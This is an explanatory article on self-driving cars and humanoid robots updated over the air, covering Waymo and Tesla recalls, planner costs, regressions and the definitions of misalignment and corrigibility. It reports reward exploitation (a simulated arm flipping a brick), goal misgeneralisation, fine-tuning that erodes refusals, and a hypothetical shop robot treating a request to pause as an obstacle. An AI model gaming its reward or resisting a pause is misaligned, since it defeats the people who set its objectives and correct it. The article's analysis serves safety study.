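# Humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles with continuously updated software: how goals go wrong, how updates change behaviour, and who can correct a fleet

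## What are these machines, and how does their software change?

Self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots sense their surroundings, compute a response and move, many times a second, without a person working the controls at each step. Researchers call such machines physical AI. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the term for systems that perceive and model the physical world and act on it in a continuous feedback loop. Older industrial robots and cruise-control systems follow rules that engineers wrote. In the current generation, much of the behaviour comes from neural networks trained on recordings of driving or of handling objects. Makers keep replacing these networks after the machines leave the factory. They use over-the-air (OTA) updates, which deliver new software or new model weights (the numbers that training sets inside a network) over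 a mobile or Wi-Fi connection.

A fleet is all the machines that run one maker's software and can receive its updates. An update can change how a car yields, merges or brakes without any change to its hardware, and thousands of other machines change along with it.

### Three kinds of fleet

The largest American operator of driverless taxis is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the whole driverless fleet at 4,488 by November. That figure also includes cars with the newer sixth-generation system, so growth may not explain all of the difference.

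Waymo's cars operate in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, they completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to data from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, though the only sources are unnamed people (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Reaching 8,000 would take some 3,500 more cars in the last six weeks of the year, which seems unlikely unless many are already built and in depots. Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. The Texas public register listed 803 of its vehicles on 18 October, including 349 Cybercabs, a model Tesla built for robotaxi service (Tesla Mag, 2026, *Résultats Tesla T3 2026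 en direct*). Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China.

Far more machines belong to private owners. Tesla sells software named Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver has to keep watching. Tesla states that FSD does not make the car autonomous, and UA.News' *Tesla net profit falls 43% in Q3 2026* (2026) repeats this caveat. At the end of September 2026 FSD had 1.74 million active paying users, 67% more than a year before. That number includes monthly subscriptions and one-off purchases but not free trials, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* (2026). Tesla has delivered more than 10 million vehicles, so cars with paying users are almost certainly a minority of those it can update. The share is growing, and Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving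 and not for the car* (2026) quotes Tesla's figure of over 75% for new North American deliveries.

Humanoid robots are the youngest of these fleets and the hardest to count. China's national register, which gives each robot a 29-digit identity code, held over 28,000 machines by late May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). Newer figures cover production and shipments, and they differ widely. China's industry ministry reports more than 40,000 humanoids made in the country in the first half of 2026 and expects 100,000 for the year, according to *工厂、商超都在用，年产量冲刺10万台，重大“机”遇如何抓住？* (2026) from 央视财经, the state broadcaster's finance channel. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports the market researcher Counterpoint's figure of just over 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months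 of the year, more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter. That leaves about 22,000 worldwide for the first half, little more than half of what the ministry reports for China alone.

Figures from a rival tracker, Smart Analytics Global, imply a still lower world total of about 19,000. They give the Chinese maker AgiBot about 8,400 robots and 44% of the first-half market, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Unsold stock could explain some of the gap between production and shipments, but not all of it, because 日照新闻网's *5家企业、3维评估、4类场景* (2026) cites an industry report that gives the same 40,000 as shipped, and notes that the institutions count by different definitions. Growth is fast on any of these counts, since Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids in the whole of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot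 report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

The three fleets also differ in who has the machines. Waymo owns all its cars, and it stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it used its own information about each car's software to identify those affected by a defect. A privately owned car gets its update when the owner leaves it where it can connect and lets the installation run. Many humanoids go to laboratories and developers, who write their own programs on top of the maker's software, so the maker knows, at best, only the part of the software that it supplied.

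### From sensing to movement

The learned part of such a machine is its policy, the function that turns what the machine senses into what it does next. It can be written as a = π(o, g; θ), where the policy π takes recent observations o and a goal g, such as a route or an instruction, and returns an action a. θ stands for the policy's weights, often billions of numbers. The action changes the surroundings, the sensors register the change, and the calculation starts again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey that shares its title with the Shanghai monograph, stress that a task is complete only when the physical effect has occurred. They give the example of a gripper that closes as commanded but doesn't secure the cup.

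In traditional driving software, one module detects cars and pedestrians, another predicts where they will go, and a planner picks a path. Engineers define what data passes between them. An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this chain with one network. It takes camera images, the car's speed and the intended route, and outputs a path for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers train the whole network together, usually at first to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, so they don't have to write a rule for a case like a double-parked van on a hill. However, when the car makes a mistake, they often can't trace it to a single module. Some systems combine the two designs.

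A vision-language-action (VLA) model does the corresponding job for a robot with arms, taking camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputting robot movements. Encoders convert the images and words into lists of numbers in a common format, which one large network processes together. OpenVLA, one of the models that Gao and colleagues survey, combines two pretrained image encoders, one trained to match pictures with text and the other suited to finer visual detail. An output stage turns the network's result into changes in joint angle or hand position, typically a short series of movements at a time, and a faster controller makes the motors follow them. Pretraining on pictures and text teaches the model what a mug looks like, but it has to learn how to grip one from demonstrations, simulation or the robot's own attempts.

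A language model may act as a planner above the policy. Given the instruction to find a cup, wash it and put it away, the planner selects from a list of skills that the robot can execute (locate, grasp, rinse, place) and passes them down one at a time. The planner can take seconds to work, while the layers below correct a slipping grip within a fraction of a second. A robot's behaviour can therefore change because somebody replaced the policy, the planner or even just the list of skills.

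### How much humanoids do by themselves

Many humanoids do less on their own than their videos suggest. A person with a headset or hand controllers can steer the robot from another room. A dance routine is usually a recorded motion, with learned software only keeping the robot upright. Other robots do act on their own policy, but on one task in a closed-off area. None of the shipment counts separates these modes, so the figure of 38,000 shipments doesn't show how many robots work autonomously.

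In a research firm's survey cited by 央视财经, only 1.64% of customers had robots in actual production use. Counterpoint's associate director Ethan Qi, as summarised by IT之家, attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and says factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage. At Unitree, the second-largest maker, research and education brought in 73.6% of humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, according to 日照新闻网. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has proposed a threshold for large-scale use, which he presents as one the industry has not yet reached. In 80% of unfamiliar settings, the robot should complete about 80% of tasks from a spoken or written instruction.

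Bogle and Corpuz (2026), two engineers at the Oregon maker Agility Robotics, write in *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* that the company's robots work in warehouses and factories "alongside humans". A Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished places Agility's robots inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Both descriptions can be true of one building, but at that site a plastic wall separates the staff from the robot and its mistakes. The report also gives the usual contrast between a welding robot, which follows fixed rules and is "deterministic", and a humanoid with AI, which is "probabilistic". These terms are loose, because a network with fixed weights may well return the same output every time it receives the same input. However, engineers cannot list all the inputs beforehand.

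### The path of one update

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection on a police officer's hand signal. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo began sending out an update for the fault in mid-September. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Makers go through similar stages between an event like this and its fix, though the details differ.

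Makers use field data to update the policy. Each machine records its sensor readings and the policy's actions, and the maker collects the recordings from around a crash, a hard stop or a moment when the driver took over. Engineers look for similar moments elsewhere in the fleet, mark what the machine should have done and build variants in simulation. They then retrain the policy on the enlarged data, adjusting the current weights θ until a candidate set θ′ handles the new cases. Engineers call this fleet learning when the data come from many deployed machines and the result goes back to all of them. For example, IT之家 reports that Galbot, a Chinese firm with robot-run shops, keeps refining its model on real transactions.

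Gao and colleagues require candidate weights to be validated before release, and add that releasing a policy does not by itself activate it on any robot. To validate the weights, engineers replay recorded situations with them, run simulations, and test the machine on a closed course or with staff on board. They check that the fault is gone and look for regressions, which are things the old version did correctly and the new one does not. Retraining a network can cause regressions in behaviours nobody meant to change, because all its behaviours share the same weights.

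A candidate that passes becomes a release, which is one identified version of the software and model that all or part of the fleet will run. A release contains more than the model's weights. Bogle and Corpuz list software, configurations, models, calibrations and credentials among what Agility sends over the air, and a wrong calibration of the wrist camera could make a good policy perform badly.

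The maker then signs the package by using a private key, which only the maker should hold, to produce a short code from the package's contents. The machine checks the code with a matching public key and refuses the package if anything in it has changed. A valid signature shows where the software came from, but not how well it drives.

Makers usually update a fleet through a staged rollout, sending a new release to a small share of the machines first and widening the share if nothing goes wrong. During a rollout, the fleet runs at least two releases at once. Waymo's hand-signal update took about seven weeks to reach all its cars. Poor connections make rollouts take longer. Agility's robots work on unreliable Wi-Fi, so the company uses declarative deployment, in which a central service stores a description of the software each robot should have and the system keeps correcting differences until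 the robot matches it.

Many systems install updates using a spare partition, a second area of storage as large as the one the machine runs from. The update downloads to the spare partition while the machine keeps working. At the next restart, with the car parked or the robot docked, the machine starts from the new partition. If its start-up checks fail, it returns to the old one, which still holds the previous software. This return is called a rollback, and a maker can also order one for the whole fleet. Automatic rollback catches software that fails to start, but it misses an update that starts normally and makes the car brake half a second late. Somebody then has to notice the change in the operating data and decide to roll back.

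Bogle and Corpuz put quick repair ahead of preventing failures as a way to keep robots available for work. This priority is familiar from web services, where an outage ends when the server returns. It suits robots less well, because repairing a robot that has dropped a crate on someone's foot does not undo the injury.

A maker can also change what a fleet does without a new model. Waymo halted freeway trips across the United States after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, while it worked on a fix. An operator can impose a limit like that much faster than it can retrain a network.

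### Frozen between releases, or learning in service

The weights θ usually stay frozen between releases, but the machine's behaviour can still vary. Gao and colleagues point out that new observations change the machine's estimate of where things are, and so its next action, without changing the weights. The machine can also store records or skills in a memory for later use without retraining. For example, a household robot with frozen weights could store the fact that the cups are in the left-hand cupboard and go straight there the next day.

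The weights of a system that learns during deployment change while it is in service. Two robots that left the factory with the same release would develop different policies as their experiences differed, and the version number would no longer identify the policy either one runs. Tests before release would cover only the policy each robot started with.

### Faults, goals and correction

Waymo addressed the hand-signal fault with a software recall, a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is an update. The recall covered the entire fleet because any car that lost sight of an officer could show the same weakness. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many machines fail together because they share a fault or a trigger. They can protect against the learned model's errors by adding a runtime safeguard, a separate mechanism that checks or overrides the model while the machine operates.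 An example is an emergency brake that responds to radar distance alone. An automated vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place.

A goal-directed system takes actions that training or planning has selected because they score well against an objective. The system is misaligned if it pursues an objective other than the one the responsible people intended, whatever the cause. Many failures don't fit this definition. For example, a car that loses an officer's order to wait once the officer is out of view may have the right objective but a faulty memory. A car would be misaligned if training had rewarded it for never holding up traffic and it edged past an officer in plain sight, though both failures could cause the same damage.

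A system is corrigible if it is disposed to let the people responsible for it stop, change or replace it. Corrigibility hardly matters when the policy is frozen and a separate installer updates it, because the policy has no part in its own replacement.

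## In what sense do they pursue goals, and how can a goal go wrong?

Engineers use the word "goal" for at least three things in these machines. In a planner, it means the cost, a number that the planner makes as small as it can. In a trained policy, it means the reward, the score that training used to favour some behaviours over others. In a robot that takes spoken or written orders, it means the instruction, which a language model turns into a plan. One robot can have all three, and none of them requires the machine to want anything.

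### The cost that a planner minimises

A planner generates candidate paths for the next few seconds, scores each one and picks the one with the lowest score. The score is usually a weighted sum, J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, where each c measures something undesirable about the path (passing close to a truck, braking hard, leaving the lane) and each w determines how much that counts. Engineers set the weights by hand or tune them on data. If the weight on one harm is too low compared with the others, the planner accepts that harm to avoid a lesser one, even though every component is working as designed. When an event is uncertain, the planner multiplies its penalty by its estimated probability.

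A planner's choice depends on both its weights and its estimates. Suppose a car on a freeway approaches some cones. Path A keeps well away from the surrounding traffic and has a hazard cost of 1, but there is a 0.3 chance that it leads into a closed work zone. Path B squeezes between two trucks and has a hazard cost of 4, but no chance of entering the zone. If P is the penalty for entering the zone, path A costs 1 + 0.3P and path B costs 4, so the planner takes A whenever P is below 10. If the perception system lowers its estimate to 0.2, that threshold rises to 15. With P set at 12, the car would therefore choose B under the first estimate and A under the second, even though the weights are the same.

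| Estimated chance that A enters the zone | Cost of A if P = 12 | Cost of B | Choice if P = 12 | Planner takes A if P is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 13 | 4 | B | 3 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 4 | B | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 4 | A | 15 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 4 | A | 60 |

The threshold is the difference between the two hazard costs, divided by the estimated chance. As the estimate approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, so no penalty can keep the car out of a zone that it doesn't recognise at all. If the penalty is below 3, the planner would drive into a work zone even if it had identified the zone with certainty, and better cameras wouldn't change that. Somebody watching the car pass between the cones could not tell whether it had failed to recognise the zone or the penalty was too low.

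The penalty can also become too low even if no one changes it. Suppose engineers respond to a near miss with a truck by raising path B's hazard cost from 4 to 7. At an estimate of 0.3, the threshold rises from 10 to 20, so the penalty of 12 no longer keeps the car out of the zone.

### The reward that shaped a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a score for the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robot models and defences against them, gives the standard formal version, with a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over the time steps t. A deployed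 machine usually no longer uses the reward and just runs the trained policy, which consists of whichever behaviours scored well.

Reward exploitation happens when a policy collects the reward without doing the task. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red toy brick on another brick. One of their rewards depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is stacked. The arm learned to flip the brick upside down, because that also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. This is an old result from simulation, but the same thing can happen wherever engineers reward a measurement that stands in for the task.

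A similar failure in driving could arise in a more ordinary way. Suppose a maker scored its driving policy by how rarely the driver takes over. A driver who is late for work may well let the car speed, so the policy could improve its score by speeding. The count of takeovers would be accurate, but the car would behave in a way the maker didn't intend.

Wrong generalisation is harder to find in training, because the policy does the task correctly there. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so both had earned the same reward. A driving policy could similarly learn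 to pass slow vehicles from data in which doing so was nearly always fine.

Many robot policies have no reward of this kind. Li and colleagues report that makers of vision-language-action models mostly use imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning. They collect demonstrations, often from people who steer the robot remotely, and adjust the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l; θ) ].

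Here aₜ is the demonstrator's action at time t, o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed up to then, and l is the instruction. The loss falls as the policy assigns a higher probability to the demonstrator's action. The policy has no score to exploit, but it can copy the demonstrators' bad habits along with their skills. For example, if the drivers in the data roll through stop signs, a policy that imitates them accurately will do the same.

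A robot trained on demonstrations, without a reward, can also generalise wrongly. Suppose that every demonstrator puts the mug on the left-hand shelf, which happens to be empty. The data fit "use the left shelf" and "use the empty shelf" equally well, and the two rules lead to different actions only in a kitchen where the left shelf is full.

### The instruction that a language model interprets

Li and colleagues give the example instruction "Pick up the red block and place it in the bowl", which leaves little room for interpretation. People at home or at work are rarely that exact. If somebody tells a humanoid to clear the desk before visitors arrive, the planner has to decide what counts as clutter and where it should go, and it might put a half-finished tax return in the recycling. In this invented case, the robot would recognise the papers, grip them securely and drop them in the right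 bin. Its mistake would be to interpret the instruction too broadly, because the speaker left out a limit that a colleague would have assumed.

A misread instruction can also lead a robot to plan with the wrong costs. VoxPoser, an early system that Li and colleagues mention, used a language model's reasoning to produce cost maps, which mark the regions that the arm should avoid or move towards. If a similar system interpreted "quickly" to mean that the shortest route matters most, it could give a low cost to the space around a glass vase. The motion planner would then minimise that cost correctly and knock the vase over.

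Li and colleagues point out that errors also compound over a long sequence of steps. A robot that misunderstands the first part of a job may carry out the rest well and make the result worse.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

The best public evidence of misplaced priorities in a deployed fleet comes from Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles in June 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Road crews had planned these zones in advance, so a warning could in principle have reached the cars before they set off. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into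 lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

According to the notice, a car could enter a zone and drive through it at speed because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo mentions only a failure to recognise signs in the Phoenix events, but gives both explanations, joined by "and/or", for the Bay Area events. Misplaced priority therefore accounts for at most seven of the 13 events. Waymo doesn't identify the other hazards or explain how its software represents priority, which could be a numerical weight, an order of rules or something a network learned. It left the form's field for the cause empty.

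The remedy is more informative. Waymo's original filing of 17 June described it only as software to detect and avoid construction zones, along with new operating protocols. The amended version of 2 July lists changes that improve the recognition of zones, rank them more appropriately against other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it may be inside one. In the invented example, these correspond to a better estimate of the chance, a higher penalty, and less damage if both are still wrong. The old ranking probably contributed to at least some of the May events, because Waymo would have had little reason to change the ranking if it had found only a recognition fault. It might still have made the change purely as a precaution.

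WCBI's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes Elliot Slade's ride from San Mateo to San Francisco in May, when his car went through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade recalled merging lanes, cars "all over the place", construction signs and flashing lights, and said the car sped up. The software may have missed the signs, or it may have detected them and given more weight to getting clear of the merging traffic. His account fits either explanation, because he would have felt the same acceleration in both cases.

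Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed some freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. Less than five months later, it recalled cars again for entering closed freeway lanes. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's motor-vehicle department had by then barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", after three cars separately entered restricted work zones in Burlingame. According to The Straits Times, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The June changes evidently didn't cover every closed lane, but the remaining fault could have been in either recognition or ranking.

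The California department also cited a Waymo car that tried to get around a highway patrol car during a "traffic break", in which an officer weaves slowly across all the lanes with lights flashing to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the officer anyway because an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. The Waymo may have learned to pass slow vehicles and done so here, where the vehicle was slow on purpose, or it may have failed to recognise the weaving as an order. We can't tell which from the car's path alone.

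Other Waymo recalls also suggest competing aims. In the flooded-road recall of May 2026, the car detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's published filing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The defect description mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests but does not establish a conflict between waiting for the bus and clearing the way for a vehicle such as an ambulance.

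### Objectives that Tesla chose on purpose

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent an update to the drivers who were testing an early version of FSD. It introduced a function called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions:

- the driver had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings;
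- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable it. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries.

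Nothing in the filing suggests that the software malfunctioned. American traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but many human drivers roll through empty intersections, and Tesla wrote a careful rule for doing the same. The car's objective was the one Tesla intended, so the car was not misaligned in the sense used here. Tesla and the regulator disagreed about what the car should do. The rule also depended on what the car detected. If the cameras had missed a cyclist, the car would have treated the intersection as clear of cyclists.

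"Mad Max" is a more recent choice of the same kind. Tesla first used the name for a driving mode in 2018 and revived it for FSD in October 2025. Reports of cars speeding and rolling through stop signs soon followed, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Mad Max is the fastest of five speed profiles. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of its owner's manual, describes them as follows.

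| Profile | What Tesla's manual promises |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit. The manual lists posted limits among the factors that determine the car's speed, along with the chosen profile, navigation data, the speed of surrounding vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. On this description, the limit influences the car's speed but doesn't cap it.

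NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max mode and said the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. It sent its formal questions in December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 crash-reporting submissions and four media reports, and covers red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings. It doesn't mention Mad Max or list speeding as a violation. The investigation is therefore mainly about cars that may have failed to do what Tesla intended, rather than about an objective that Tesla chose.

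Drivers have limited control over that objective. Earlier versions of FSD let them set a top speed, but Tesla dropped the setting with version 14, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, calls such a setting an "anti pattern", a programmers' term for a tempting but bad design. The profiles also change between updates. Some owners complain that Standard is too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the limit. The slow Mad Max is the better candidate for misalignment, since it departs from the behaviour described in Tesla's manual. Owners still pay the fines, and TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes a driver in Colorado who blamed the software after police caught him speeding.

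In Europe, part of the objective of Tesla's driver-assistance system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving there, has been a published cap on how far it may exceed the speed limit. The old version could exceed the limit it had recognised by up to 50%, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has approved changes that lower the maximum to 10% and return the margin to zero whenever the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, which relies on the news site Electrek.

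In September 2026, before this change, a Belgian road-safety group found that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). Depending on how far over they went, the cars may have stayed within the margin that the regulator had approved. The group also saw the system try to pass cyclists illegally, which a speed margin cannot explain. The car may have missed a sign, or its network may have learned overtaking habits from places with other rules.

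### Are these just software defects?

A sceptic could accept all these accounts but still find the word "misaligned" unnecessary. Waymo and Tesla reported their cases on the same form that carmakers use for faulty seat belts. "Missed sign", "wrong weight" and "illegal setting" are more precise than "misaligned". Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks in June without a theory of machine goals. The word may also lead people to imagine a car with secret plans, which none of these recalls gives evidence of.

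For a planner with explicit weights, the sceptic is mostly right. Engineers can find the number, change it and call it a bug. The term is useful mainly for asking something that "defect" does not bring up, which is whether the machine would have done the same thing if it had perceived everything correctly. In the invented example, a planner with a penalty of 8 takes path A when it puts the chance of entering the work zone at 0.3, but avoids the path once it is certain, so better perception would fix the problem. With a penalty of 2, the planner enters the zone even when it is certain, so improving the cameras would not keep the car out.

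The answer also affects how engineers test the software. They can look for recognition faults by showing it many signs, cones and lighting conditions. To find a misplaced priority, they need situations in which two aims conflict and the software has perceived the scene correctly, such as a clearly marked work zone beside a truck that is drifting out of its lane. A test set with thousands of work zones on empty roads would miss the problem, because the vehicle can avoid those zones without compromising another aim.

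Learned policies strengthen the case for a separate term. Popov's simulated arm had no bug in the usual sense, since the program computed the reward as the researchers had written it and the arm maximised it. The error was in the reward. When a policy generalises wrongly, even the reward can be right. No line of code contains the goal that the policy learned, so engineers have to infer it from behaviour in situations that training did not cover.

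The term has a weakness, though, because whether it applies depends on whose intentions count. At the rolling stop, Tesla and the driver who had enabled the function both wanted the car to keep moving, although the law required it to stop. Calling that car misaligned would make a decision by people look like a fault in the machine. With the speed profiles, Tesla controls most of the objective while the driver is legally responsible, so the two may disagree about whether the car is working properly.

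The goals in these cases are all narrow. A car's planner compares paths over a few seconds, and its task ends with the trip, so a bad priority leads to a bad path. A broader goal would give the machine more ways to satisfy it. Suppose a humanoid in a shop is told to "put this box on that shelf". It could drop the box or choose the wrong shelf. If it were told to "keep the shelves full until closing time", it could strip one aisle to fill another, block a customer from taking the last packet, or treat a request to pause as an obstacle, because a pause would leave shelves empty.

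More aims also create more possible conflicts. Engineers have to rank 10 pairs correctly when there are five aims, and 190 when there are 20. Tesla may be moving towards a broader objective of this sort. IT之家 describes a shift from reducing driver takeovers to training the car to suit its occupants' personal preferences. Those preferences vary from one driver to the next, and other road users, such as cyclists, have no part in setting them.

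## How does an update change behaviour?

An update can make a car or a robot behave differently even if its maker doesn't change the objective. The maker may retrain the policy, fine-tune it for a new job, alter a setting, or change the code around a network without changing its weights. The field evidence on these changes comes from road vehicles. The evidence on robots comes from laboratory fleets, whose designers measured task success much more closely than hazards.

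### Retraining moves many behaviours at once

All of a network's behaviours share the weights θ, so retraining for one of them can disturb the rest. Suppose engineers retrain a driving policy to recognise a new roadworks sign. Each training step moves the weights slightly, in the direction that reduces the error on the new scenes:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_new(θ)

Here L_new is the error on the new scenes, ∇L_new is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the size of the step. The error on any other scene i then changes by approximately

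L_i(θ′) − L_i(θ) ≈ −α ∇L_i(θ) · ∇L_new(θ).

The product on the right compares two directions. If they mostly agree, scene i improves too, as when training on orange signs also helps with orange cones. If they are opposed, scene i gets worse, although nobody meant to change it. The formula holds only for one small step, and retraining takes thousands of steps, so engineers can't use it to predict which behaviours will get worse. They have to run the old and new releases on the same scenes and compare the results.

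The overall pass rate is a poor guide to how an update changes behaviour. If the old release passes 960 of 1,000 test scenes and the new one passes 970, the new release may still fail some scenes that the old one passed.

| | New release passes | New release fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release passed | 940 | 20 | 960 |
| Old release failed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

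The new release fixes 30 scenes and breaks 20. The two totals alone would fit any number of regressions from 0 to 30. They also count every scene equally, so they wouldn't show whether the 30 fixes were for jerky lane changes and the 20 regressions involved pedestrians at night. Two-thirds of the new release's failures are in scenes that the old one handled, so a driver who has learned where the old software needed watching would be relaxed when they happen.

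Averages can hide losses in real experiments too. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy with HG-DAgger, a method in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail and the recordings are used as training data. The average score over eight tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but the score for brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. A drop that small could be chance, but someone who saw only the average would not know to check it.

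### Forgetting, and the loss of safety behaviour

If the new training data contain no examples of an old skill, training can change the weights that produced it. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix old recordings into the new data, which is called replay. This protects only behaviour in the situations those recordings cover.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, treats forgetting as a safety problem. An update may improve overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety. For example, a humanoid that carries boxes all day almost never has to open its fingers to free a caught sleeve. A few weeks of box-carrying data would contain many firm grips and perhaps no releases of that kind.

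Engineers can't simply forbid forgetting, because some of it is useful. A robot with a new gripper, for example, should stop moving as if it had the old one. But good results on new tasks don't show that a robot has kept its old skills. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding from LIBERO, a benchmark for robots that learn tasks one after another. Plain fine-tuning carried knowledge forward to new tasks better than purpose-built methods did, but it was worse at retaining old tasks.

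Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour learned earlier in training. The clearest evidence comes from chatbots. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a commercial language model on just ten harmful examples removed much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Harmless training data also weakened this tendency, though less. Many robots use a language model as their planner, so fine-tuning the planner on household chores might make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. This is an inference from text models, and it doesn't apply to the low-level policy, which usually has no tendency to refuse requests.

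A machine's stored memories can also weaken its safety behaviour, even if nobody retrains it. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a study of software agents in which safety training gradually lost its effect as the agents accumulated memories they had generated. The agents also unintentionally introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused their own tools. A household robot that remembers past jobs could lose the effect of its safety training in the same way, even if its model weights stay fixed.

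### Settings and surrounding code

A changed setting is the easiest kind of change to understand and reverse. Tesla introduced its rolling stop in one update and removed the driver's control over top speed in a later one. In both cases an engineer could identify the changed line. The effect may still be abrupt, as when the planner in the work-zone example switched paths.

Updates to the code around an unchanged model are harder to reason about. If a network receives its camera images a tenth of a second late, it will steer according to where things were. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a fleet of 96 robots controlled from cloud servers, explains a similar hazard. Suppose the program that runs one robot crashes while waiting for the server's reply, and the reply arrives after a replacement program has started. If the new program carried it out, the arm would move based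 on an outdated observation, and no error message would appear. The system therefore labels each message with the identity of the program that sent the observation, and the replacement discards anything addressed to its predecessor. An update that broke this labelling could make a robot dangerous even though the model's weights stayed the same.

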